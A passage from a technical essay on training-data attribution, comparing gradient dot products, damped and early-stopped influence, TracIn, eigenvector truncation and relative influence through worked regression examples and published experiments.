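which is the mean eigenvalue divided by the root mean square eigenvalue. It cannot fall below 1/√p. For two parameters that floor is 0.71, however extreme the condition number, while for 20 parameters it is 0.22. A test in two dimensions is therefore a lenient one.

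The four-point data violate the assumption, because A and D have larger residuals than B and C. The first formula would give 0.68 for that query instead of the actual 0.96. The formulas are best read as a rough guide to how a given Hessian affects the scores when the residuals have no pattern.

### Yang and colleagues' linear test

Yang and colleagues compared the dot product with the influence formula on artificial data. They used a standard generator to draw two-dimensional clusters that a straight line can separate, with 150 training points and 100 test points. They flipped the labels of 10 training points, fitted logistic regression, and computed both scores for each training point, using the summed gradient of the evaluation examples as the query. They described the correlation between the scores as near-perfect and the order of the points as consistent. Both scores were negative for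 the points with flipped labels and positive or near zero for the rest. They also scored the same kind of data for fairness and for robustness to manipulated inputs, and again concluded that the dot product was a good surrogate.

They do not give a correlation coefficient, the spread of the clusters or the condition number, so we can only guess at the cause of the agreement. The round clusters that the generator draws by default would not by themselves explain it, because the distance between clusters stretches the Hessian along the line that joins them. Suppose two clusters with a variance of 1 in every direction are centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and the model, fitted without an intercept, is equally confident about every point. The mean square of the first coordinate is then 9 + 1 = 10 and that of the second is 1, so the condition number k is 10 and the sign threshold is 0.82.

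The choice of query may explain more. Each evaluation example contributes a gradient of (p_i − y_i)x_i. If the right-hand cluster has label 1, the model's probability there is slightly too low, so the gradients point left. In the left-hand cluster, the probability is slightly too high and the inputs are negative, so the gradients also point left. When the gradients are summed, their components along the line joining the clusters add up and the components across it cancel. Because the data are symmetric about that line, its direction is an eigenvector of the Hessian. The summed gradient therefore lies almost exactly along an eigenvector, and the dot product ranks the training points correctly at any condition number.

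A single query in the same data would behave differently. For one at (3, 1), the correlation formula gives 0.76.

The flipped labels also raise the correlation. A mislabelled point has a residual close to 1 in size with the wrong sign, whereas most other residuals are small. Both scores contain the residuals, so both put the mislabelled points at the bottom, and ten extreme values out of 150 have a large effect on a Pearson correlation. The test is therefore a fair demonstration that the dot product can find mislabelled points in a tidy dataset, but a weak test of what happens when H^-1 is left out.

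Yang and colleagues note that the dot product can fail when a model is far from convergence and has noisy gradients. The four-point regression shows that it can also fail after convergence. The model fits the data exactly and its loss is convex, but the dot product still gives half of the points the wrong sign. Yang and colleagues' half-moon data, which need a neural network, raise a different problem because the reference is also uncertain.

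### Tests on less tidy features

Images of handwritten digits are a harder case because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, pixels near the border hardly vary, and no pixel value is negative. In *dattri*, a software library and benchmark for tracing predictions to training data, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) fitted logistic regression with 7,840 parameters to 5,000 such images. They refitted the model without each image in turn and correlated the resulting changes with each method's scores. They also measured the linear datamodeling score. This involves summing a method's scores over subsets of the training data to predict each subset's effect, then taking the rank correlation between those predictions and the effects found by retraining on the subsets.

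In Deng and colleagues' summary, influence with an explicitly computed Hessian did much better than random on both measures, while the gradient dot product did better than random, but not much better. The methods that approximate H^-1 by iteration mostly matched the explicit version. On a third task, finding mislabelled images, the dot product got the same top grade as influence. So with the same model and images, leaving out the curvature led to a lower grade on the effects of removing data, but not on finding label errors. This is to be expected if label errors can be detected mostly from their residuals.

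Deng and colleagues compared each method with retraining, not with the other methods, so their results do not show how often the dot product and influence disagreed in sign or order. The pixels are also correlated, unequally spread and not centred, so it is unclear how much of the gap each of these problems causes.

Yang and colleagues also used logistic regression on real data, with 51 features describing bank customers, 39 features of celebrity photographs and 385 features of online comments. They tested whether the scores help defend a model against manipulated inputs. After they relabelled the training points that each method identified as harmful, accuracy under attack averaged 78.4% with the dot product and 76.0% with LiSSA, which estimates H^-1 g_q from random samples of the training data.

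The results varied widely between datasets around these averages. The dot product was ahead by almost nine percentage points on the photographs and behind by almost three on the comments. These results support the dot product as a practical tool. They are weaker evidence that it agrees with exact influence, because Yang and colleagues compared it with estimates of influence, even though a Hessian with 385 rows is easy to invert. A method can also improve the accuracy while choosing different points than exact influence would.

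### Centring and standardising

Some of the disagreement comes only from the choice of units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres makes the feature's values 1,000 times larger and its coefficient 1,000 times smaller, and the model makes the same predictions. The feature's component in every gradient also grows by a factor of 1,000, so its contribution to each dot product grows by a factor of a million. Exact influence stays the same, because the change in the Hessian cancels the change in the gradients. Exact influence also stays the same under any other invertible linear change of the features, provided that there is no ridge term.

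We can also choose units that suit the dot product, because the sign guarantee holds in any units as long as the cosine and the condition number are computed in the same ones.

Centring each feature, by subtracting its mean, removes a common and severe cause of error in the dot product. For example, a regression with an intercept and one feature with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 has a Hessian of n times the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (10, 101), whose condition number is about 10,400. The cosine between two gradients would have to exceed 0.9998 for the sign of the influence to be certain. After centring, the Hessian is n times the identity, and the dot product is exactly proportional to influence. Features that are never negative, such as pixel values, have a milder form of this problem. They made every image with the query's label look helpful when Koh and Liang dropped H^-1.

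Dividing each centred feature by its standard deviation then gives all of them the same spread. In the four-point regression the features already have a mean of zero, so standardising only divides the first by 3 and the second by 1. The query becomes (1/3, 2) and the dot products become 7, −1.67, 1.67 and −7. These are exactly four times the influence scores, and the scores for B and C now have the right sign.

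### Using only the diagonal of the Hessian

The same repair can be applied to the score instead of the data. Keep the diagonal entries H_jj of the Hessian, ignore the rest, and compute

Σ g_qj g_ij / H_jj

where the sum runs over the parameters. This takes p divisions in place of a matrix inversion. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) uses it for a classifier of handwritten digits, and notes that the cost per example then grows in proportion to the number of parameters instead of its square.

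In linear regression, H_jj is the sum of squares of feature j, so the diagonal score is the dot product after dividing each feature by the square root of that sum. Numerical analysts call this rescaling Jacobi preconditioning and use it to solve linear equations faster. *Optimal Diagonal Preconditioning Beyond Worst-Case Conditioning* (2025) proves that, of all rescalings of individual features, it minimizes one measure of how uneven the eigenvalues are, their arithmetic mean divided by their geometric mean.

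In logistic regression, standardising the features and using the diagonal of the Hessian differ slightly, because the weights p_i(1 − p_i) make H_jj depend mostly on points near the decision boundary. A feature can vary widely over the whole dataset but little near the boundary. Standardising would then scale it wrongly, whereas the diagonal of the Hessian would scale it correctly.

The sign guarantee depends on the condition number, which neither repair always lowers. *Interpretable Personalization via Policy Learning with Linear Decision Boundaries* (2020) finds that dividing by the standard deviations lowers it with high probability if the correlation matrix is diagonally dominant, meaning that each feature's absolute correlations with all the others add up to less than 1. If the largest of these sums is s, Gershgorin's theorem places every eigenvalue of the standardised Hessian between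 n(1 − s) and n(1 + s), so a cosine above s is always enough for the sign guarantee to hold. With two features, s is |r|.

Without that condition, rescaling can increase k, and *Optimal Preconditioning is a Geodesically Convex Optimization Problem* (2025) gives two matrices for which it does. Suppose a regression has six features in two uncorrelated groups of three. Features in the first group have a variance of 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.5, and those in the second have a variance of 2 and pairwise correlations of −0.4. The eigenvalues, divided by n, are 0.5 and 2 in the first group and 0.4 and 2.8 in the second, so k is 2.8/0.4 = 7. Standardising halves the second group's eigenvalues to 0.2 and 1.4, which raises k to 2/0.2 = 10.

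A result by van der Sluis, recalled in *Structured Semidefinite Programming for Recovering Structured Preconditioners* (2023), limits the damage. The condition number after this rescaling is at most m times the lowest that any rescaling of individual features could reach, where m is the largest number of non-zero entries in a row of the matrix. In *Optimal Diagonal Preconditioning*, Qu, Gao and Hinder (2022) show how to compute the best rescaling for matrices of up to 200,000 rows, and find that it can do significantly better than the usual rules. For a small model, computing the best rescaling isn't worthwhile, because inverting H takes less work.

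### What correlated features leave unrepaired

No rescaling of individual features can remove a correlation between them. For two standardised features, the diagonal of the Hessian is n in both places, so the diagonal score is just the dot product divided by n. The omission is easy to write down. With H inverted in full,

x_q^T H^-1 x_i = [ x_q^T x_i − r (x_q1 x_i2 + x_q2 x_i1) ] / ( n(1 − r²) )

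and the dot product lacks the term with r, which compares the first feature of one example with the second feature of the other.

For example, a regression predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.8. The query house is 1 standard deviation above average in area and 0.2 above in number of rooms. For the training house, these values are 0.2 and 1. The model underestimates both prices by 1. The dot product of the two gradients is 0.4, which makes the training house appear helpful, but its exact influence is −1.2/n, so it is harmful.

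The eigenvectors explain the change of sign. One is overall size, where area and rooms rise together, and the other is area relative to rooms. The two houses are alike in size, which contributes 0.72 to the dot product, and opposite in the balance of area and rooms, which contributes −0.32. But most houses with a large area also have many rooms, so the data determine the price of size much more precisely than the price of area relative to rooms, with curvatures of 1.8n and 0.2n. Influence divides each contribution by its curvature, giving 0.4/n and −1.6/n. The training house shifts the model's weight from area to rooms, which lowers a prediction for the query that was already too low.

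With many features, weak correlations add up. If the features are standardised and the assumption about the residuals holds, the expected correlation between the dot product and influence over all pairs simplifies to

1 / √( 1 + (p − 1) R )

where R is the average squared correlation between two different features. This is convenient because it requires only the correlation matrix. For 20 features that all have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, it gives 0.75, and k is 6. If all the correlations are 0.5, it gives 0.42, and k is 21, compared with a k of 3 for two features with the same correlation. Standardising has already done all it can in both cases.

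More elaborate approximations have a similar limit. Hong and colleagues describe one for neural networks that rotates the parameters into approximate eigenvectors, then corrects the scale of each new coordinate. They point out that if the rotation is wrong, the correction cannot restore the remaining coupling between coordinates. Their experiments do not include the identity matrix or a plain diagonal in the original coordinates, so they do not measure how much either would lose.

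The complete fix is to whiten the features, which means replacing them with uncorrelated combinations of equal spread. In linear regression, the dot product of the whitened gradients is proportional to exact influence. But whitening requires the full p-by-p matrix and its eigenvectors, so it takes about as much computation as the inverse that the dot product was meant to avoid.

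## How damping and short training bring the two scores together

The gradient dot product and exact influence are two ends of a continuous range of scores. Adding a constant to the Hessian before inverting it moves influence towards the dot product. Predicting the effect of a few more training steps, instead of the effect of a complete refit, has much the same effect. Published influence scores for large models usually involve one or the other, so they often lie between the two ends.

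### Adding a constant to the curvature

Damping adds a positive constant d to every diagonal entry of H before the inversion. The eigenvectors stay the same and every eigenvalue rises by d. With the gradient components a_j and b_j from before, the score becomes

damped influence = Σ a_j b_j / (λ_j + d)

Directions with curvature far above d keep almost their old weight of 1/λ_j, while those far below d get a weight of about 1/d. If d is much larger than the largest eigenvalue, every weight is about 1/d, so the score is about the gradient dot product divided by d.

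In the four-point regression, the eigenvalues are 36 and 4. The products a_j b_j are 9 and 6 for point A, and 3 and −2 for point B.

| Damping d | Weight of the flat direction divided by weight of the steep one | Score of A | Score of B | Expected correlation with exact influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1.75 | −0.42 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.98 | −0.18 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 0.41 | −0.03 | 0.86 |
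| 60 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 1.16 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.79 |
| Gradient dot product | 1 | 15 | 1 | 0.78 |

With damping d, the score of B is 3/(36 + d) − 2/(4 + d), which is zero at d = 60. At higher damping, the score has the same wrong sign as the dot product.

The last column covers all pairs of queries and training points, under the same assumptions as the earlier correlation formula for the dot product. If f_j = λ_j/(λ_j + d) is the fraction of its exact weight that direction j keeps, the correlation is

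Σ f_j / √( p Σ f_j² )

The fractions become steadily more uneven as d grows, so the correlation keeps falling. In the four-point regression, more than half of the fall occurs while d lies between the two eigenvalues, and raising d from 60 to infinity lowers the correlation by only another 0.03.

The condition number of the damped Hessian is (λ_max + d)/(λ_min + d). Setting d equal to λ_max brings it below 2, however small λ_min is. The damped score and the dot product must then have the same sign whenever the absolute gradient cosine is above 1/3, by the earlier sign rule.

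Unlike a ridge term, damping is not part of the training loss, so any change it causes in the score is an error relative to exact influence. The effect of a given damping value depends on the scale of the Hessian. For example, a damping of 0.01 on a Hessian averaged over 1,000 training points is equivalent to a damping of 10 on the summed Hessian.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, derive damping from a penalty of d/2 times the squared distance the parameters move. They use the penalty to keep the parameters in the region where a quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate, and to stop them from moving infinitely far where a neural network's loss curves downwards. If we drop the Hessian from this approximation, only the penalty limits the movement. Removing point i then shifts the parameters by g_i/d,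 and the score is again the dot product divided by d.

*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) notes that heavy damping makes the computation stable but biases the result, because it targets the inverse of a different matrix. The obvious way to choose d is to compare the scores with retrained models, which takes a lot of computation. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) studies how to choose such settings without retraining. Its analysis assumes that the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is small, so it applies to models with nearly flat directions.

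### Stopping after a few steps

Exact influence assumes that the model reaches a new minimum after the data change. Suppose instead that we restart gradient descent from the fitted parameters, with one point reweighted, and stop after T steps.

Each step moves the parameters by s times the negative gradient of the summed loss. At the fitted parameters that gradient is zero, so nothing would move without a change in the data. Now give point i the weight 1 + ε. If δ_t is the displacement after t steps along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the slope in that direction is λδ_t + εb, ignoring terms in ε². The next displacement is therefore

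δ_(t+1) = (1 − sλ) δ_t − sεb

Starting from zero, T steps give a geometric series:

δ_T = −εb [ s + s(1 − sλ) + … + s(1 − sλ)^(T−1) ] = −εb × (1 − (1 − sλ)^T) / λ

Setting ε to −1, as for exact influence, gives a score of the same form as before, in which each product a_j b_j has the weight

(1 − (1 − sλ_j)^T) / λ_j

After one step, the weight is s in every direction, so the score is exactly s times the gradient dot product. While sλ_jT is small, the weight is about sT. If sλ_j is below 2, the weight approaches 1/λ_j as T grows, and the score approaches exact influence.

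With s = 0.01, the four-point regression gives:

| Steps | Weight of the steep direction | Weight of the flat direction | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.038 | −0.006 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.084 | −0.085 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.246 | −0.408 |
| No limit | 0.028 | 0.250 | −0.417 |

B has the sign of the dot product through step 3 and the sign of the exact influence from step 4. The steep direction reaches 99% of its final weight after 11 steps, but the flat direction takes 113. A larger step would speed up both, but above 2/36 the steep direction diverges. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, so when the condition number is high, the flattest direction needs many steps, and so does the move from dot product to influence.

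Stopping early resembles damping. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) approximates T steps of size s as a damping of 1/(sT). For small steps, the finite-training weight is always larger than the damped weight, by at most about 30%. This difference matters when positive and negative products nearly cancel. By this rule, B should change sign at a damping between 25 and 33, but it changes sign at 60.

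Wang and colleagues study a different computation with the same formula. LiSSA estimates H^-1 g_q by adding up the same geometric series term by term, so stopping it early adds unintended damping. Wei and colleagues, for example, ran LiSSA for 5,000 iterations and divided the Hessian by the smallest number between 10 and 500 that kept the series from diverging. If we read that number as 1/s, the unintended damping was between 0.002 and 0.1, while the damping they chose was 0.01. A method called an influence function can therefore be closer to a dot product in the flat directions.

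### TracIn

TracIn applies the one-step approximation to the original training run. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. The method follows the query's loss through training and records how it changes whenever a given training point is used. A step of size s on point i alone lowers the query loss by about s g_q^T g_i, with both gradients taken at the current parameters. In the ideal version, every step uses one training point, so the changes credited to all the points add up to the total fall in the query loss.

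*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls these conditions unrealistic. In practice, each step uses a batch of examples, and many optimisers also carry over momentum from earlier steps. Garima and colleagues' practical version computes gradients only at saved checkpoints, copies of the parameters from different stages of training:

TracIn = Σ_c s_c g_q(θ_c)^T g_i(θ_c)

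where θ_c are the parameters at checkpoint c and s_c is the step size there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

More checkpoints would not supply the curvature, however. To see what is missing, suppose that we leave out point i's contribution at step t and follow the consequences to the end of the run. The parameters after that step differ by s_t g_i(θ_t). Every later step k multiplies this difference by I − s_k H_k, where I is the identity matrix and H_k is the Hessian of the loss that the step reduces. To first order, the effect on the final query loss is

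s_t g_q(θ_T)^T (I − s_(T−1) H_(T−1)) … (I − s_(t+1) H_(t+1)) g_i(θ_t)

summed over all steps t that used point i. TracIn drops every factor in brackets and takes the query's gradient at θ_t instead of at the final parameters θ_T. The dropped factors describe how later training corrects the effect of an earlier step. In the restart experiment they are the powers of (1 − sλ) in the geometric series. Without them, the weight would be sT in every direction, no matter how long the training lasted.

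When gradient descent runs on all four data points from coefficients of zero with s = 0.01, the query's residual after t steps is 1 + 0.64^t + 2 × 0.96^t, and B's is 1 + 3 × 0.64^t − 0.96^t. Both are positive at every step, and the dot product of the two inputs is 1, so B's score is positive at every checkpoint and in any sum of checkpoints. But refitting without B lowers the query loss by 0.49.

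Methods that follow the whole run, such as SOURCE from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), keep the factors in approximate form. Wang and colleagues describe SOURCE as dividing training into a few segments and treating the gradients and the curvature as constant within each. This gives a finite series per segment, like the one above. Such a series gives a perfectly flat direction a weight of only sT, so the method can work without damping. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) compares methods on language models and runs SOURCE without damping.

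Extra checkpoints can still help find wrong labels. In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) gave random labels to a fifth of a set of handwritten digits and trained a network with 800,000 parameters on the whole set. They ranked the examples by self-influence, the score of a training point with itself as the query, and measured average precision, which is 100 when all the corrupted examples come first. TracIn scored 94.0 with the last checkpoint and 98.7 with ten.

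When they trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 10, without a penalty on large parameters, these figures fell to 39.9 and 72.1. The network had overfitted. I think it had learned many of the wrong labels by then, which left small residuals and therefore small gradients at the last checkpoint, while earlier checkpoints still had large ones. With the penalty, the last checkpoint alone scored 97.9. The earlier checkpoints therefore probably added information about the residuals rather than the curvature.

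### Further training as the reference

Wei and colleagues built a reference for people who have the final model but no record of how it was trained. They start from the final parameters and train further, once with all the data and once without point i. The difference in query loss between the two runs measures the model's sensitivity to that point. Subtracting the run with all the data matters because neural networks have rarely reached a minimum, so further training would change them even if no point were removed. They also average over many runs with the data in different orders. For a strictly convex loss, training further to the minimum gives the same parameters as refitting from scratch, so the reference equals the leave-one-out effect.

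They tested eight methods on six datasets:

| Data | Model | Training points left out in turn | Most further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength and building energy use (regression) | Two hidden layers of 128 units | 100 per dataset | 500 epochs |
| Credit risk (FICO) | The same | 100 | 200 epochs |
| Income above or below $50,000 (Folktables) | The same | 100 | 25 epochs |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-9, an image network | 50 | 10 epochs |
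| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | BERT | 50 | 1 epoch |

They repeated each run with 100 random orders of the data and used a tenth of the original step size. One BERT run took about 12 minutes on a graphics processor, so the 5,000 BERT runs took about 1,000 hours. For each query, they computed the cosine similarity between a method's list of scores and the list from further training. This similarity is 1 if the lists are proportional, and it is different from the gradient cosine.

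The gradient dot product started with some of the highest similarities of any method, then declined as training continued. Similarities for LiSSA and conjugate gradients, another iterative solver, held steady or improved, but they never reached the dot product's best values within the training that Wei and colleagues ran. DataInf tries to include curvature, but it behaved like the dot product, and the similarity between the two was typically above 0.95. Rank correlations showed much the same pattern.

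The finite-training formula predicts part of this. In the four-point regression, the dot-product scores match the reweighted model's more closely through step 7, and the exact influence scores match them more closely from step 8 on. The curves should cross once training has had time to move the parameters along the flat directions. Small steps, which Wei and colleagues used, delay the crossing. The formula cannot explain why influence scores remained a poor match in some of the longer runs, since in a quadratic model those scores would eventually be exact. The approximate solvers, the damping and the shape of a neural network's loss could each contribute.

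Wei and colleagues found that the similarity to further training rose with damping, as the formula suggests, and was higher at 0.01 than at 0.001. Over a short run, more damping should help because it reduces the weight of directions in which training has not yet moved far. Wei and colleagues suggest using damping to interpolate between the two kinds of method, hoping to combine good initial agreement with slower decay. The rule d ≈ 1/(sT) implies that the best value depends on the length of training.

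Agreement was much lower for photographs and text. For the film reviews, almost all of the 50 reference scores were close to zero, with one or two large ones at either end, and the methods reproduced this pattern poorly. Averaging over more runs raised the similarity in every case, with most of the gain in the first 10 or 20 runs, so random variation in the reference explains some of the low values but not all.

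Scores from further training can also help identify wrong labels. Wei and colleagues flipped a fifth of the labels among the left-out points and measured how well the reference scores separated the mislabelled points from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After one epoch the result was 0.995 for the film reviews, 0.76 for credit risk and 0.63 for income. But when they retrained the two regression networks from scratch, the gradient-based scores were nearly uncorrelated with the leave-one-out effects. The favourable results for the dot product therefore apply to how the finished model responds to a little more training, not to how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without the point.

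### Do the flat directions matter?

Damping and early stopping both reduce the weight of flat directions. Schioppa and colleagues go further and remove most of these directions. They use Arnoldi iteration, a method for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, and compute influence from those eigenvectors alone. Any other direction gets a weight of zero, whereas damping would give it a weight of up to 1/d. Dropping these directions makes the method fast enough for networks with 300 million parameters, and Schioppa and colleagues also argue that small eigenvalues do harm.

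One of their arguments is that noise in the estimated Hessian affects flat directions most. For a big network, people estimate the Hessian from samples of the data. If the error is equally large in all directions, the variance of the resulting parameter shift is proportional to 1/λ², so a direction with a hundredth of the curvature has 10,000 times the variance. Suppose both eigenvalues in the four-point regression are uncertain by 2. The steep direction's weight then lies between 1/38 and 1/34, while the flat direction's lies between 1/6 and 1/2.

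They also prove that an error of size ε along an eigenvector raises the quadratic approximation of the training objective by only ε²λ/2, which is tiny when λ is small. I find this less convincing because the approximation describes the training loss, not the query loss. The same error changes the query loss by about a_j ε, which need not be small. In the four-point regression, dropping the flat direction gives A a score of 0.25 instead of 1.75 and B a score of 0.08 instead of −0.42, so B has the wrong sign again, even without noise. Keeping the direction gives B a score between −0.92 and −0.25 even with the uncertainty of 2, so noise affects the size of the score much more than its sign.

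In a model with many parameters, a cutoff can discard nearly all of the directions that contribute to exact influence. Under the assumptions of the correlation formula, all directions contribute equally on average. Scores computed from k of the p directions then have an expected correlation of √(k/p) with the full scores, which is 0.18 for 100 directions out of 3,000.

One result from a small network nevertheless supports Schioppa and colleagues. The network had 3,000 parameters, so they could compute the exact Hessian, and they trained it for 500,000 steps with a penalty to bring it close to a proper minimum. With enough dominant eigenvectors, their method found corrupted labels better than the exact Hessian did. They attribute this to near-zero eigenvalues, which distort the inverse. The results also improved steadily as they added eigenvectors.

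Their larger tests gave mixed results. On the network with 800,000 parameters, 100 dominant eigenvectors gave an average precision of 92.9, slightly below the 94.0 of a plain dot product at the last checkpoint. For a translation model, they shuffled the translations of 256 out of 4,096 sentences. Using 10 eigenvectors gave 47.8, compared with 31.3 for an approximate dot product based on 10 random projections of the gradients. Both methods used 10 projections, but 10 random projections give a noisy estimate of the dot product, so this comparison doesn't show how well the full dot product would have done.

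Wang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about flat directions. Their method, ASTRA, uses an approximate inverse of the curvature to speed up the geometric series, so the flat directions converge in hundreds of iterations instead of thousands. They evaluated it with the linear datamodeling score, retraining models on 100 random halves of the data. ASTRA scored about 0.5 in many settings. For an image network on CIFAR-10, averaging over several trained models gave a score of 0.6, while the approximate inverse alone scored 0.25.

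To find out which directions were responsible, they restricted the scores to directions with an eigenvalue above 0.1, then above 0.01, and so on down to 0.00001. They did this for networks trained on digits and on pictures of clothing, with light damping of 0.0001. Leaving out the low-curvature directions clearly reduced the linear datamodeling score. The ordinary series, started from the gradient dot product, converged early in the high-curvature directions, and its score kept rising as it converged in the low-curvature ones. They plot these results for only one arbitrary query and use approximate eigenvectors, which limits the evidence.

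The two groups used their scores for different tasks. Schioppa and colleagues ranked training points by self-influence, Σ b_j²/λ_j. When the eigenvalues are positive, no term is negative, so dropping directions can't make the score negative. In linear regression, self-influence is the squared residual times the leverage, and a cutoff changes only the leverage, so a wrong label with a large residual will usually stay near the top of the ranking. Predicting how retraining affects a different query involves both positive and negative products, and the flat directions can determine the result. Schioppa and colleagues write that their findings may not apply to other uses of influence.

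A single experiment could test this explanation. It would compute all the Hessian eigenvectors of a network with about 3,000 parameters, then score the same training points with flat-direction weights of 1/λ, 1/(λ + d) and zero. It would test each version on finding wrong labels and on predicting the effects of retraining, and repeat the tests with Hessians estimated from samples of different sizes and with different lengths of training. If the difference in task explains the dispute, a weight of zero should do little harm to label detection but a lot to the retraining predictions, even with the exact Hessian. If noise explains it, a weight of zero should do better than the other weights on both tasks when the samples are small, and this advantage should disappear as they grow. Short training should favour 1/(λ + d) with d near 1/(sT), since the parameters would barely have moved along directions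 where λ is much smaller than 1/(sT).

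## Gradient cosine, relative influence and gradient length

Damping and short training change the weight given to each direction in parameter space, while other substitutes change the weight given to gradient length. The gradient cosine ignores length, relative influence keeps the Hessian but divides by how much a training point changes the model, and a third kind of score uses only length.

### Why a few points top every list

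The dot product of two gradients is the cosine of the angle between them multiplied by both lengths, so the length of a training point's gradient multiplies its score for every query. For example, the training gradients (6, 8) and (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction but have lengths of 10 and 1. With a query gradient of (1, 0), their dot products are 6 and 0.6, while both cosines are 0.6. For any other query, the dot products still differ by a factor of ten and the cosines are still equal. The exact influences also differ by a factor of ten, because multiplying g_i by ten multiplies H^-1 g_i by ten.

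A long gradient can also outrank gradients that match the query far better. A gradient of length 10 outranks a perfectly aligned gradient of length 1 whenever its cosine with the query exceeds 0.1. With 20 parameters and query gradients in random directions, this would happen for about a third of queries, and the same point would rank last for another third.

For a given input, the gradient's length is proportional to the size of the residual in linear regression and to |p_i − y_i| in logistic regression. If a logistic model gives a mislabelled example's label a probability of 0.01, that example's gradient is 99 times as long as that of an equally large input whose label gets 0.99. Long gradients therefore belong mostly to badly fitted points. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that high-loss training examples dominated their text classifiers' influence rankings across many queries. Normalised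 scores produced more varied rankings.

In language models, gradient length also depends on the amount of text. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) searched 365 million passages for the sources of factual statements. Without scaling the gradients to unit length, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages, because these tend to have large gradients.

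Equal gradient lengths don't remove the whole problem. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, scored 30,000 training segments against 480 pieces from each of four music generators. They standardised the scores for each piece and averaged them over all the pieces. All six methods, including the gradient cosine, gave scores with a noticeable part common to every piece. A cosine can have such a part if the query gradients share a direction, because any training gradient along that direction scores well for all of them.

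### Two versions of relative influence

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) proposed two scores that normalise influence but still use the Hessian. They wanted to stop outliers and mislabelled examples from filling the lists that people use to explain a prediction.

Both scores change each point's weight by a different amount, so that every point disturbs the model equally. Changing the weight of point i by ε moves the parameters by −ε H^-1 g_i. The first score fixes how far the parameters move, which makes ε proportional to 1/|H^-1 g_i|, where the bars denote length:

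g_q^T H^-1 g_i / |H^-1 g_i|

It answers the question: if every training point could move the parameters by the same distance, which one would change the query loss most?

The second score fixes the disturbance to the model's losses in general. The loss on an example z changes by −ε g_z^T H^-1 g_i. The mean square of this change is ε² g_i^T H^-1 M H^-1 g_i, where M is the average of g_z g_z^T over examples. If the labels follow the model's own predicted probabilities and there is no ridge term, M equals H/n, and the mean square simplifies to ε² g_i^T H^-1 g_i / n. Holding it constant gives

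g_q^T H^-1 g_i / √( g_i^T H^-1 g_i )

The measure now identifies the point that would change the query loss most if all points disturbed losses equally on average. The expression under the root is the point's self-influence.

People use the name "relative influence" for both versions. Dawid and colleagues use the first for their small physics network. Hanawa and colleagues use the second, as do Pezeshkpour and colleagues, and both groups also divide by √(g_q^T H^-1 g_q), which turns it into the cosine between H^-½ g_q and H^-½ g_i.

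The two versions can reach their maximum at different training gradients. The first is largest when the parameter shift H^-1 g_i points along g_q, which generally requires g_i itself to point in a different direction. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second is largest when g_i points in the same direction as g_q, so no training point can score higher than a copy of the query.

If H is a multiple of the identity, both versions rank the training points exactly as the gradient cosine does. Heavy damping has nearly the same effect, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes for the first version. Relative influence takes more computation than plain influence, because both denominators require multiplying every training gradient by the inverse Hessian. This takes little computation with 20 parameters but a lot with an iterative solver in a large network.

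Neither version of relative influence estimates the size of a removal effect, and neither does the gradient cosine. Removing any point sets its ε to −1, while relative influence uses a different ε for each point, and a cosine is not in units of loss. Suppose the two gradients of lengths 10 and 1 come from two points in a linear regression that have the same input and residuals of 10 and 1. Their leverages are equal, so removing the first shifts the coefficients exactly ten times as far as removing the second, but all three normalised scores rate the points as equal.

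### Whose length to divide by

Dividing by the length of the query's gradient doesn't change how that query ranks the training points, because it divides every point's score by the same number. It only affects comparisons between queries, or sums over several of them, where a badly predicted query would otherwise count for more.

Dividing each dot product by the length of the training gradient can change how training points rank. For a query gradient of length 1, a training gradient of length 10 with a cosine of 0.2 has a dot product of 2, while one of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 has a dot product of 0.9. The first ranks higher by dot product but lower after the division.

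In the four-point regression, the gradient lengths differ by a factor of three:

| Point | Gradient length | Gradient cosine | Exact influence | Influence divided by length of H^-1 g_i | Influence divided by √(g_i^T H^-1 g_i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.49 | 0.71 | 1.75 | 2.21 | 0.82 |
| B | 3.16 | 0.14 | −0.42 | −1.58 | −0.59 |
| C | 3.16 | −0.14 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 0.59 |
| D | 9.49 | −0.71 | −1.75 | −2.21 | −0.82 |

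The cosine has the same wrong signs for B and C as the dot product. These signs are wrong because the dot product omits the curvature, and dividing by a length can't correct them because a length is always positive. Relative influence still contains H^-1, so it has the right signs for B and C but repeats the error of exact influence for D, whose removal actually raises the query loss.

Normalising also makes the estimated effect sizes less accurate. Removing A raises the query loss 8.2 times as much as removing C. The estimated ratio is 4.2 with exact influence and 1.4 with both versions of relative influence.

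With the same Hessian, a training point identical to the query would score 2.05 on the first version, below A's 2.21, but 1.01 on the second, above every point in the table.

### Gradient length as a score

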